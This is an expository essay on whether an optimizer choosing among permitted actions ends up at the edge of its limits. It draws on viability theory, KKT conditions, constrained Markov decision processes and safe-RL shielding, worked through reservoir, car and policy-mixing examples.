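# Whether optimizing within a permitted set of actions pushes behaviour to the set's boundary

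## Goals stated as sets of permitted actions

Some goals name a quantity for an agent to maximize. Others only set limits and let the agent do anything within them. A water company's licence to run a reservoir, for example, may require only that the water level stay between two marks. On any given day the company can release a lot of water or a little, as long as the level stays between them.

Suppose the company also sells the water it releases. Nobody who drafted the licence wanted a low reservoir, but a company that sells as much as the licence allows may keep the level at or near the lower mark for most of the year. The general question is whether an optimizer with its own objective, choosing freely among permitted actions, will tend to end up at the edge of what is permitted. The question arises for dams, fisheries and firms, and also for AI systems, which engineers often train to maximize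 a reward while a separate rule limits what the system may do. If so, people who write limits instead of objectives may find it just as hard to specify what they want through the limits.

Much of the mathematics of such goals comes from viability theory, a branch of applied mathematics close to control theory. Aubin (2011), in *Overview and Organization*, dates the theory to 1976 and says it aims to find, for each state of a system, the controls that keep the system within its constraints.

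### Constraint set, viability kernel and regulation map

In this theory a system has a state, such as a water level, and at each step an agent chooses an action, such as a release. The state and the action together determine the next state. For systems that move in discrete steps, Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, builds on three objects:

- The *constraint set* K contains the states in which the system has to stay. (Aubin's own word for it is "environment".)
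- The *viability kernel* of K contains the states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K forever.
- The *regulation map* R assigns to each state x in the kernel the actions that lead to another state in the kernel. In symbols, R(x) = {u ∈ U(x) : φ(x, u) ∈ Viab(K)}, where U(x) is the set of actions available at x, φ(x, u) is the next state and Viab(K) is the kernel.

The *permitted set* at a state is the set of actions the agent may take there. It can come from a regulation map computed from a model of the system, or from a written rule, such as a licence condition or an operating manual. A written rule may forbid some harmless actions and allow some harmful ones.

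Aubin proves that the regulation map is the largest map that keeps the system viable. Every action in it leads to a state in the kernel, and every state in the kernel has at least one such action, so a system that follows the map never leaves the kernel. Any action outside the map takes the system out of the kernel, and from there no course of action can keep it in K forever. The proof also holds if an agent discards permitted actions, as long as at least one remains in each state. The system therefore stays within its limits however the agent chooses from the map, even if it always picks an action at the edge.

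An optimal policy, unlike a set of permitted actions, usually assigns a single action to each state, because it comes from ranking all the available courses of action by some measure and taking the best. It includes more than one action for a state only when those actions tie for best.

### Why people want such goals

One attraction of stating a goal as a permitted set is that it requires less knowledge. Optimal control theory looks for the course of action with the lowest total cost. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) lists the strong assumptions this requires: a decision maker who operates the controls, enough information about the future to put a cost on each course of action, and decisions fixed at the outset, even if they are conditional. Aubin thought that this much knowledge is often unavailable in economic and social systems. To write a constraint, a person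 only has to judge which states are acceptable.

The saving is only partial, because computing a regulation map still requires a model of what each action leads to and a lot of computation. The standard algorithms work through tables of states, which Aubin notes become very large once the state has more than four or five dimensions.

Permissions also leave room for other aims. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) cites work on a hydroelectric dam whose operator maximizes profit while farming and recreation impose a seasonal limit on the water level. Nobody has to value a day's boating in units of electricity. Each group of users states its own limits, and the shared constraint set is the overlap. If the limits do not overlap, Alvarez and colleagues assume that the groups negotiate until they do.

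A wide permitted set is also useful in practice because an agent with several acceptable actions can cope when one of them fails or becomes unavailable. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, use this idea to compare designs for running robots. They compute every combination of state and action from which the robot can keep running, before deciding what the robot should do. Two simple leg models, one with a linear spring and one with a jointed leg that stiffens nonlinearly, had the same viability kernel, but the jointed leg had far more viable actions within it. They also imagine a machine that can recover from every state, so its kernel is as large as possible, but that has only one viable action in each state, which leaves its controller no freedom.

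### A reservoir

In a small reservoir model, for example, the level x must stay between 2 and 10. Two units of water flow in at each step, and the operator chooses a release u between 0 and 4, so the next level is x + 2 − u.

The next level must be at least 2, so u can be at most x. It must also be at most 10, so u must be at least x − 8. Together with the valve's limits, these bounds give a permitted set that runs from max(0, x − 8) to min(4, x).

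| Level now | Permitted releases | Possible next levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 6 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
| 9 | 1 to 4 | 7 to 10 |

At level 2, the operator may not release more than flows in. At level 9, the operator must release at least 1, or the water will pass the upper mark. At any level from 4 to 8, the limits on the water level don't restrict the release, so the operator may use the full range of the valve.

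With an inflow of 2, the viability kernel is the whole constraint set, because a release of 2 holds any level steady. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure for finding kernels by elimination. It starts with the constraint set, removes every state from which all acceptable actions lead outside the set, and repeats with the remaining states until there are none left to remove. With an inflow of 2, the first round removes nothing. If the inflow were 5, the level would rise by at least 1 at every step even with the valve fully open. The first round would remove the levels above 9, the second those above 8, and the ninth would leave nothing. The requirement to stay between 2 and 10 would still be clear, but no operator could meet it for long.

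### A car approaching a wall

More often the kernel contains some, but not all, of the constraint set. Consider a car that must not hit a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Its state consists of its distance from the wall and its speed. At a speed of v m/s it needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not yet hit the wall, but the viability kernel contains only those in which the wall is at least v²/10 metres away.

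A car travelling at 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall is therefore inside the constraint set but outside the kernel. It has not violated any constraint yet, but even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

The permitted set shrinks as the car gets closer. Suppose the driver sets the pedals once a second. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the driver may brake or coast but may not accelerate, since one second of coasting already uses up the spare 20 m. At 40 m and the same speed, full braking is the only permitted action.

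Alvarez and colleagues give a similar case, in which farms feed phosphorus into a lake. The farmers need to discharge some minimum amount, and everybody wants the concentration in the lake to stay below a ceiling, because too much phosphorus causes eutrophication, a shift to murky, oxygen-poor water. Some states of the lake satisfy both limits today but lie outside the kernel. The water is still clear, but the concentration will pass the ceiling even if the farmers cut their discharge as fast as they can.

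If an agent can instead change its action at any instant, every action is permitted throughout the interior of the kernel, and the restriction appears only at the edge. Maderner (1991), in *Regulation of Control Systems under Inequality Constraints*, found this unsatisfactory because it lets a system run into the edge at full speed. Take a system that must keep x at or above 0 and can choose its velocity freely. The ordinary regulation map permits a velocity of −1 at every positive x, however small, and forbids it at 0. Maderner's narrower map requires that x plus the velocity be at least 0, so the system has to slow down as it approaches 0. The system can then get arbitrarily close to 0 but cannot reach it in finite time.

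### Four boundaries

These examples contain four different boundaries, and it is easy to confuse them when discussing whether optimization pushes behaviour to "the" boundary.

| Boundary of | Reservoir | Car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| the physically possible actions | releases of 0 and 4 | full throttle and full braking |
| the permitted set | 0 and 3 at level 3; 0 and 4 at level 6 | full braking and coasting, at 60 m |
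| the constraint set | levels 2 and 10 | the wall |
| the viability kernel | levels 2 and 10 | 40 m from the wall |

Releasing 4 at level 6 is less worrying than releasing 3 at level 3, though it looks more extreme. The release of 4 is an extreme action, but it lies on the boundary of the permitted set only because the valve opens no further, and the next level is 4, well above the lower mark. The release of 3 does not open the valve fully, but it is the most that the limits allow at that level, and it brings the water exactly to the lower mark.

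At 40 m, the car is on the boundary of the kernel but far from the boundary of the constraint set. A passenger would see 40 m of empty road, although the driver has no choices left.

In some systems, an action at the boundary of the permitted set also brings the state to the boundary of the constraint set. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues model hake and anchovy off the coast of Peru, with a minimum stock and a minimum catch for each species. Under their growth assumptions, the heaviest permitted fishing effort on both species reduces each stock to exactly its minimum by the next period. Later claims about "the boundary" therefore need to specify whether it is the boundary of actions or of states, and whether reaching it in actions also means reaching it in states.

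### Permissive strategies

Computer scientists arrived at much the same structure by modelling a controller and its environment as two players in a game, and asking how the controller can meet a specification whatever the environment does. An ordinary strategy picks one move in each situation. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) studies multi-strategies, which allow several. The reasons for using them resemble those for viability constraints. A controller with several moves can cope if one is briefly unavailable, and engineers can combine multi-strategies for different specifications, ideally into one that satisfies them all.

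One strategy is more permissive than another if it allows more behaviours. A safety specification, which requires that something bad never happen, has a maximally permissive strategy. Like the regulation map, this strategy allows every move that is sure to lead to a position from which the controller can still win. Other specifications may have no such strategy. Suppose the water company must test its spillway on some day, but may choose which. A rule that allows at most one day of waiting meets the requirement, as does a rule that allows two days, or a hundred, and each is more permissive than the last. A rule that allows unlimited waiting does not meet the requirement, because the company might never run the test.

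Researchers have found ways around this. *Parity* games cover a broad class of specifications about what happens infinitely often. For these games, *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) describes an earlier definition under which a permissive strategy must win and include the behaviour of every winning strategy that depends only on the current position. Bouyer and colleagues instead assign a penalty to each move that a strategy blocks and look for the strategy with the lowest average penalty. They prove that one always exists, so their definition always gives a most permissive strategy, while the older comparison may not.

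### Shielding

The same construction is now used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a filter, which they call a *shield*, between the learner and its environment. The shield can go before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, or it can go after the learner and replace only the unsafe actions.

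To build the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues set up a safety game from the specification and a coarse model of the environment. They compute the winning region, the positions from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does within the model. The shield then allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead back into that region. It works like the regulation map, but with an opponent in place of a known inflow. It is also permissive, like the map. Alshiekh and colleagues want the shield to interfere as little as possible, and they prove that it blocks an action only where there is a real chance of a later violation in the model.

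Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, and the tank might overflow before the valve could close again. The shield thus has to account for what could happen seconds later, as the driver must at 40 m. Within these limits, the learner must heat the water with as little energy as possible, without being told how energy use depends on the level. If the heater happens to use the least energy when the tank is almost full, the shield does not discourage the learner from keeping it almost full.

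When a shield placed after the learner replaces an unsafe action, the designer has to decide what reward to give the action the learner originally proposed. If the unsafe proposal receives the reward of its safe replacement, the learner has no reason to stop making it, and unsafe proposals can become part of the policy it learns as best. Punishing the proposal discourages it but does not guarantee that it will disappear. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases. The shield limits what the agent does, but it may not change what the agent would do without it.

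More recent work also uses a shield to limit the available actions and lets the learner choose among them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revises the shield as new data come in, so it does not need a finished model at the start. It defines a shield as any rule that assigns a set of allowed actions to each state. If the learner's preferred action is outside that set, the paper's implementation substitutes the allowed action with the highest reward by the learner's estimate.

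### Something must still choose

Choosing one action from a set of permitted actions requires a *selection rule*, which may be an objective, a habit, chance or a person. Viability theorists acknowledge this need. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues treat finding the viable actions and selecting among them as separate steps. In the simple economy that Aubin sketched in 1982, each allocation of goods has a set of prices that would keep consumption within the available resources. In a free market, Adam Smith's invisible hand picks a price from that set, while in a planned economy an office has to compute one.

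Optimization over time is only one candidate for the selection rule. For social and biological systems, Aubin suggests that short-sighted, opportunistic, conservative or lazy rules may describe the selection better, since they rely on present or past knowledge rather than on forecasts. In the designs for shielded learning, by contrast, the selection rule is an optimizer that maximizes a *second objective*, one that is not part of the permission, and the designers add the shield so that it can do so freely.

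When the reservoir is at level 6, an operator who sells water will release 4, and one who wants a full lake for the summer will release nothing. An operator who keeps to last year's setting may release 2, and one who draws lots may release any amount between 0 and 4. The regulation map permits all of these releases without ranking them.

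## When the best permitted action lies on the boundary

Two operators can run the same reservoir under the same licence, both maximize revenue, and still release different amounts of water. Suppose one sells water at a fixed price of 1 per unit. The other sells in a small market where the price falls as supply grows. If it releases u units, each sells for 5 − u, so its revenue is u(5 − u), which peaks at a release of 2.5 units.

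| Level now | Permitted releases | Best release at the fixed price | Best release at the falling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2, at the water limit | 2, at the water limit |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 3, at the water limit | 2.5, inside |
| 6 | 0 to 4 | 4, at the valve's limit | 2.5, inside |

The fixed-price operator always releases as much as the licence and the valve allow. The other operator does so only at level 2, where the licence forbids the release that would earn the most. The standard tools of constrained optimization describe this difference in general terms.

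### Conditions for a constrained optimum

Let an agent choose an action u to maximize an objective f(u), subject to limits gᵢ(u) ≤ bᵢ. A limit is an *active constraint* if it holds with equality at the chosen action. Otherwise there is *slack*, the distance bᵢ − gᵢ(u) that remains. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, named after three mathematicians who worked them out between 1939 and 1951, attach a number λᵢ, the *multiplier*, to each limit. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state them for minimization. For maximization they become:

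- *Feasibility*: the action respects every limit, gᵢ(u) ≤ bᵢ.
- *Sign*: no multiplier is negative, λᵢ ≥ 0.
- *Complementary slackness*: for each limit, either the slack or the multiplier is zero, λᵢ(bᵢ − gᵢ(u)) = 0.
- *Stationarity*: the gradient of the objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the limits, ∇f(u) = Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(u).

Stationarity means that the direction in which the objective rises fastest points straight into the active limits. Otherwise, the agent could do better by moving along the limits. If no limit is active, all the multipliers are zero, and the condition reduces to the rule that the slope is zero at a peak.

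For the falling-price operator, the slope of revenue is 5 − 2u. At level 2 the best permitted release is 2, where the slope is 1, so the multiplier on the water limit is 1. At level 3 the best release is 2.5, which leaves half a unit of slack. The slope there is 0, so the multiplier is 0.

Complementary slackness follows from a short argument. Add to the objective a payment for unused room, L(u, λ) = f(u) + Σ λᵢ(bᵢ − gᵢ(u)). In well-behaved problems there are multipliers λ* for which the highest value of L over all actions, permitted or not, equals the best permitted value f(u*). Boyd and Vandenberghe call this strong duality. Then

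f(u*) = max L(u, λ*) ≥ f(u*) + Σ λᵢ*(bᵢ − gᵢ(u*)) ≥ f(u*).

The two ends are the same, so the sum in the middle must be zero. None of its terms is negative, so each is zero.

A positive multiplier implies an active limit, but an active limit can have a multiplier of zero. For example, at level 2.5 the falling-price operator may release at most 2.5 and would release exactly that amount even without the limit, so the action is on the boundary but the multiplier is zero.

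Boyd and Vandenberghe show that an action is optimal if and only if it satisfies the KKT conditions for some choice of multipliers, provided that f is concave (a single hill, with no dips between high points), the limits are convex, and some action satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). If f has several peaks, a lower peak can satisfy the same conditions without being the best action.

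### The multiplier as a price

A multiplier is also the rate at which the best attainable value of the objective would rise if someone loosened the limit slightly. If the regulator lowered the lower water mark by 0.1 at level 2, the falling-price operator could release 2.1 units and earn 6.09 instead of 6. The gain of 0.09 is close to 0.1, which is the multiplier of 1 times the change of 0.1.

The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* call multipliers shadow prices and illustrate them with a firm that makes several goods from several inputs. The firm should pay up to the multiplier for a little more of an input it has used up and, by complementary slackness, nothing for more of an input it has left over.

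For large changes the multiplier gives only a bound. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that loosening a limit never gains more than the multiplier times the change, and tightening it always loses at least that much. If the regulator lowered the mark by one unit, the operator would gain only 0.25 in revenue, because revenue peaks at a release of 2.5. If the regulator raised it by one unit, the operator could release only 1 and would lose 2 in revenue. A large multiplier therefore means that a stricter limit would greatly reduce revenue, but it does not guarantee that a looser one would add much.

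Unlike a map of the boundary, the multiplier measures how much an agent at the limit would gain if the limit were loosened slightly, and so how strongly its objective pushes it against that limit.

### Linear and concave objectives

Suppose the objective is linear and not constant, so f(u) = c·u with c ≠ 0. From any point strictly inside the permitted set, a small enough step in the direction of c stays inside the set. A step of length ε raises the objective by ε times the length of c, so no interior point can be the best. If the permitted set is closed and bounded, a best point exists and must lie on the boundary.

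This argument holds for a set of any shape, even one with dents or holes, and the objective need not be linear. It applies whenever, from every interior point, some small step improves the objective, as with revenue at a fixed price or any other quantity the agent always wants more of.

A concave objective can behave differently because it may have a peak. If the agent's favourite action is permitted, it remains the best action under the limits. If it also lies in the interior of the set, the limits don't affect the choice.

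Now suppose the objective f has a peak z, but neither z nor any equally good action is permitted. Then f(z) is greater than f(u) for any interior point u of the permitted set. Because f is concave, its value at a weighted average of u and z is at least the weighted average of f(u) and f(z). A step from u towards z therefore raises the objective, and a small enough step stays inside the set. Again no interior point can be the best, so the optimum lies on the boundary.

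If the payoff is not concave, the best permitted action can lie inside the boundary even when the best action overall is not permitted. Suppose a fish hatchery downstream pays the operator 5 for a release of exactly 1, and a power company pays 8 for a release of exactly 4, while other releases earn little or nothing. At level 3 the operator may release at most 3. The best permitted release is then 1, well inside the limits, even though the operator would rather release 4. Releasing slightly more than 1 earns less, and the payoff rises again only beyond the limit.

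The result changes if the limit applies only to the average release and the operator may choose the release at random. Releasing 4 with probability two-thirds and 1 with probability one-third gives an average release of 3 and an average payoff of 7. The operator can gradually raise the probability of the forbidden option, and the best choice brings the average release up to the limit. Limits on averages are common in reinforcement learning, where they lead to a much more general boundary result.

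### Occupancy measures

The usual model for such problems is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes as the common framework for safe reinforcement learning. At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a cost. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J_r(π), among those whose expected total cost, J_c(π), is at most a limit d. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. Although a policy governs many steps, selecting one is a single choice, so the same tools apply.

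One difficulty is that reward is not a linear function of the probabilities in the policy. If the agent acts differently in one state, it also changes how often it visits the others. The *occupancy measure* removes this difficulty. It records the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(state s and action a at step t).

As an illustration, take a machine that starts cool. When it is cool, it can run slowly and stay cool, or run fast and be hot at the next step. When it is hot, it has to rest for a step, which cools it. With γ = ½, four ways of running it have the following occupancy measures:

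| Policy | Cool and slow | Cool and fast | Hot and resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fast | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One coin toss at the start decides between these two | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| A new coin toss whenever the machine is cool | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Tossing one coin at the start gives exactly the average of the first two rows. Tossing a coin at every cool step gives a different result, because the more often the machine runs fast, the less time it spends cool.

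An agent can still reproduce the single coin toss with a policy that depends only on the current state. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) give a method in which the agent chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a)/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the total share of time spent in s. The machine would then run fast with probability (1/3)/(5/6) = 2/5 whenever it is cool.

Every average of two occupancy measures is thus the occupancy measure of some policy. *Linear Programming Methods* shows that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, the measures form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancy measures of policies that involve no chance. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear on this polytope, since each is a sum over state-action pairs of the pair's reward or cost weighted by its share of time, divided by 1 − γ. The control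 problem is therefore to maximize a linear function over the polytope, subject to a linear limit on cost.

### The boundary theorem

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this structure to prove a theorem about the cost limit, d. The theorem applies to processes with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards and at least one policy within the limit. If every policy that earns the highest reward attainable without the limit has a cost above d, then every optimal policy under the limit has a cost of exactly d.

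The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some optimal policy under the limit has slack, meaning that its occupancy measure ρ* satisfies J_c(ρ*) < d. Take any unconstrained maximizer, with occupancy measure ρᵣ. By assumption, J_c(ρᵣ) > d.

The unconstrained maximizer must earn strictly more than ρ*. If the two earned the same, ρ* would be an unconstrained maximizer within the limit, and the theorem assumes there are none.

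Now mix the two, with a small weight w on the unconstrained maximizer: ρ_w = (1 − w)ρ* + wρᵣ. This is the occupancy measure of some policy, because the polytope contains every such average. By linearity its reward is (1 − w)J_r(ρ*) + wJ_r(ρᵣ), which is more than ρ* earns. Its cost is (1 − w)J_c(ρ*) + wJ_c(ρᵣ), which stays at or below d as long as

w ≤ (d − J_c(ρ*)) / (J_c(ρᵣ) − J_c(ρ*)).

The right-hand side is positive because ρ* has slack, so some mixture respects the limit and earns more than ρ*. This contradicts the assumption that ρ* is optimal, so the optimal policy has no slack.

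The argument is the same as for concave objectives, with a mixture in place of a small step. It also extends to several cost limits. If no unconstrained maximizer satisfies all of them, at least one limit must be active at every optimum, though the others may have slack. If none were active, mixing in a small enough share of an unconstrained maximizer would improve the objective and still satisfy every limit.

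The theorem concerns the cost limit, not the edge of the polytope. That edge can mislead in the same way as the four boundaries of the reservoir and the car. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) counts the constraints that hold with equality at a corner of the polytope. At such a corner, with 10 states and 4 actions, at least 30 state-action pairs have a share of zero. An agent that never takes a certain action in a certain state is therefore on the polytope's boundary, even if it is far from its cost limit or has no cost limit.

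### Mixing a cautious and a bold policy

Suppose an agent can mix two basic policies, and its expected cost must not exceed 3. The cautious policy has an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 1, while the bold one has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 7.

The bold policy maximizes reward when there is no limit on cost, but it breaks the limit here. With weight w on the bold policy, the expected cost is 1 + 6w and the expected reward is 4 + 6w. The cost reaches the limit of 3 at w = 1/3, where the reward is 6. Raising the limit by one unit would add one unit of reward, so the multiplier is 1.

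| Cost limit | Weight on the bold policy | Reward | Slack | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

With a limit of 8, the bold policy is permitted, and the agent always follows it. One unit of the budget is left over because the agent would gain nothing by using it.

The multiplier λ could also be used to set a penalty that replaces the limit. In the method Kushwaha and colleagues describe, the agent maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, without a limit. If λ is 0.5, the bold policy scores 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 against 3.5 for the cautious one, and the agent always chooses the bold policy. If λ is 2, the scores are −4 and 2, and it always chooses the cautious one. The two policies tie only at λ = 1, where each scores 3. The agent is then indifferent between them, and the limit is still needed to fix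 the weight at one-third.

Many learning algorithms search for this value by raising λ in proportion to how far a policy goes above the limit and lowering it in proportion to how far a policy stays below. Here the bold policy goes 4 above the limit and the cautious one stays 2 below it. To keep λ near 1, the algorithm must therefore use the cautious policy twice as often as the bold one, which gives the bold policy the same one-third weight on average.

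The optimum in this example exceeds the limit some of the time. An agent can carry it out by making one random choice at the start and keeping to it. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that a single random choice is enough for long-run average costs, provided that the agent can steer the system from any state to any other. Such an agent has a one-in-three chance of running at a cost of 7 permanently, though its expected cost is still 3.

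A limit that must hold at every step, which Kushwaha and colleagues call an instantaneous constraint, rules this out. They give the torque limit of a robot arm as an example, since exceeding it even once can damage the hardware. The regulation map is closer to this kind of limit because it constrains each action rather than an average. If the limit of 3 applied to each run separately and the bold policy cost 7 on every run, the agent could never use the bold policy. The cautious policy would then be the best available, with 2 units of slack.

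### Exceptions to the boundary result

The boundary theorem has conditions, and each of them fails in some ordinary cases.

The most common exception occurs when the objective peaks inside the permitted set. If a safer route is also the fastest, an agent that maximizes speed takes it without using its full risk budget. Engineers can also create such a peak by adding a barrier term, a penalty that grows without bound as the agent approaches a limit.

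When permitted policies tie for the highest reward, the agent may or may not end up on the boundary. Add to the example a careful policy with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2. It earns as much as the bold policy and stays within the limit of 3, so the theorem no longer applies. Using the careful policy alone is optimal and leaves 1 unit of slack. Mixing in the bold policy with a weight of up to one-fifth is equally good, and at exactly one-fifth the agent reaches the limit. The learning algorithm, its starting point or chance will determine which of these options the agent adopts.

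Some permitted sets have no interior. When the car is 40 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the driver's only permitted action is to brake fully. That action lies on the boundary whatever the driver wants, so we can't tell from its position whether the driver is optimizing. The same is true when a licence requires a release of exactly 2.

A Lagrange multiplier may also not exist when the permitted set has no interior. If we maximize u subject to u² ≤ 0, the only permitted action, u = 0, is the optimum. Stationarity would require 1 = λ × 0, which no λ satisfies. If the limit is b instead of 0, the best value is √b, and its slope becomes infinite as b approaches 0. Slater's condition excludes this case because it requires an action that satisfies the limit strictly. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that linear limits do not need to hold strictly.

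The most important exception in practice arises when the set of policies is restricted. The proof mixes policies freely, but an agent may be unable to. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a constrained problem may have no optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning one that never chooses actions at random. Requiring a deterministic agent may therefore reduce the reward and leave slack in the constraint. In the example, the cautious policy leaves 2 units of the budget unused.

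With more limits, an agent generally has to mix more policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, show that under mild conditions a problem with J limits has an optimal mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* tightens the bound, in its own setting, to one more than the number of independent active limits. With that bound, an agent with ten limits, only one of them active, needs at most two policies.

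Neural networks also restrict the set of policies, because a network may be unable to represent the best mixture. Fan and colleagues prove that the boundary result still holds if the network can match the reward of the best policy of any kind within the limit. Every parameter setting that attains this maximum then uses the whole budget. Without that assumption, they do not claim that the best parameter setting does so.

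Training may also stop at a point that is not the best one. Fan and colleagues therefore ask when an agent with slack can gain from a small increase in cost. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost with respect to the parameters, and let the agent spend a fraction β of its slack by moving along g_c. To a first approximation, its reward changes by

β × slack × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖².

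The last factor is a local exchange rate between cost and reward. If the weight on the bold policy is the only parameter in the example, both gradients are 6, so the exchange rate is 36/36 = 1. Starting from the cautious policy, with 2 units of slack, the agent can use half the slack to gain 1 unit of reward, as shown in the first row of the table of limits.

If the exchange rate is zero or negative, using more of the budget in this way brings no first-order gain. Fan and colleagues therefore stress that leaving budget unused does not always reduce reward. But when the exchange rate is positive, they treat unused budget as an opportunity, and the training method they test deliberately pushes the policy to the limit.

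### Many limits at once

The best permitted action is less likely to lie away from the boundary as the number of limits grows. Suppose an agent chooses 20 settings, each with its own permitted range. The objective has one preferred value for each setting and falls on either side of it, and the payoff from each setting doesn't depend on the others. If any preferred value lies outside its range, the agent puts that setting at the nearest limit, which places the whole action on the boundary.

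If each preferred value has a 90% chance of being permitted, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are permitted is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, at least one limit is active.

| Number of settings | Chance that at least one limit is active |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Independence is a strong assumption. The chance stays at 10% if all 20 preferred values always fall out of range together, and it can reach 100% if they tend to do so at different times. Real limits often come in related groups, such as several rules about the same hazard, so the 88% figure illustrates the effect and should not be used as an estimate for any actual system.

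The calculation also shows that a choice can lie on the boundary of the permitted set even when most of the limits have no effect on it. On average, only 2 of the 20 limits are active, and the other 18 settings are at their preferred values.

Even a random choice is usually near some limit. If an agent picks each of the 20 settings uniformly at random from its range, the chance that all of them fall in the middle 90% of their ranges is again 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, at least one setting is within 5% of an end of its range. The optimizer's settings, by contrast, sit exactly at the limit, on the side where going further would improve the objective. Judging whether that matters requires knowing which limits are active and how large their multipliers are.

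### The condition that the slogan leaves out

Whether the best permitted actions lie on the boundary depends on where the objective itself peaks, which the slogan "optimizers go to the edge" leaves out. Suppose the objective is concave and a best permitted action exists. Then every best permitted action lies on the boundary if and only if the objective has no unconstrained maximum strictly inside the permitted set. An unconstrained maximum inside the set would itself be a best permitted action away from the boundary. Conversely, if a best permitted action lies inside the set, no nearby action is better, and for a concave objective that makes it an unconstrained maximum.

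In a constrained Markov decision process with one cost limit and free mixing of policies, every optimal policy reaches the limit if and only if no unconstrained reward maximizer has a cost below it. This is slightly more general than the theorem of Fan and colleagues, since it also covers a maximizer whose cost equals the limit. Their proof still works, because a policy with a cost below the limit would again earn less reward than the maximizer, so mixing in some of the maximizer would raise its reward without exceeding the limit.

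When an objective has several peaks, the best permitted action can lie inside the boundary even if every unconstrained maximum is forbidden, as it did for the operator with the hatchery contract. This happens when a lower peak inside the boundary scores higher than every action on the boundary, and the agent cannot approach the higher peak gradually.

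## How optimizing, unchanging and random choice behave over time

The KKT conditions describe a single choice, but a reservoir operator chooses a release every day, and each release changes the next day's permitted set. A series of releases that each lie inside the permitted set can still bring the water level to one of its limits, even when nobody is trying to maximize anything.

### Four operators

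The reservoir has an inflow of 2, a valve that releases between 0 and 4, and water marks at 2 and 10. The level starts at 8. A seller gets a fixed price and wants the money early. An owner wants to keep the level at 6. An inert operator keeps releasing 2.5 for as long as the licence permits, and a random operator draws each release uniformly from the permitted range.

| Selection rule | Level at each step | At the lower mark |
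|---|---|---|
| Sell early | 8, 6, 4, 2, 2, … | arrives after 3 steps and stays |
| Hold the level at 6 | 8, 6, 6, 6, … | never gets there |
| Keep releasing 2.5 | 8, 7.5, 7, …, 2.5, 2, … | arrives after 12 steps, then has to release less |
| Draw at random | different in every run | comes close now and then, and moves away |

The seller's run is the best one for any degree of impatience. If x₀ is the starting level and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, total sales are worth

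x₀ + 2/(1 − γ) − (1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …).

The seller can't change the first two terms. Every unit of water still in the lake at a later step reduces the total, so the seller wants the level as low as possible at every step. No permitted run is lower at any step than 8, 6, 4, 2, 2. A seller with no time preference who sells for a fixed number of steps T earns 8 + 2T minus the final level. That seller also wants the lake at 2 on the last step, but doesn't care when it gets there.

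The owner also optimizes, but the owner's objective peaks inside the limits. One large release brings the lake to 6, and a release of 2 keeps it there.

The inert operator's first 11 releases all lie strictly inside the permitted set. The falling-price operator, whose daily revenue peaks at a release of 2.5, would produce the same run if it maximized each day's revenue separately. If it plans ahead with γ = 0.9, it does best by starting with a release of about 2.44 and tapering to about 2.04. The lake still reaches its lower mark, but after 20 steps instead of 12.

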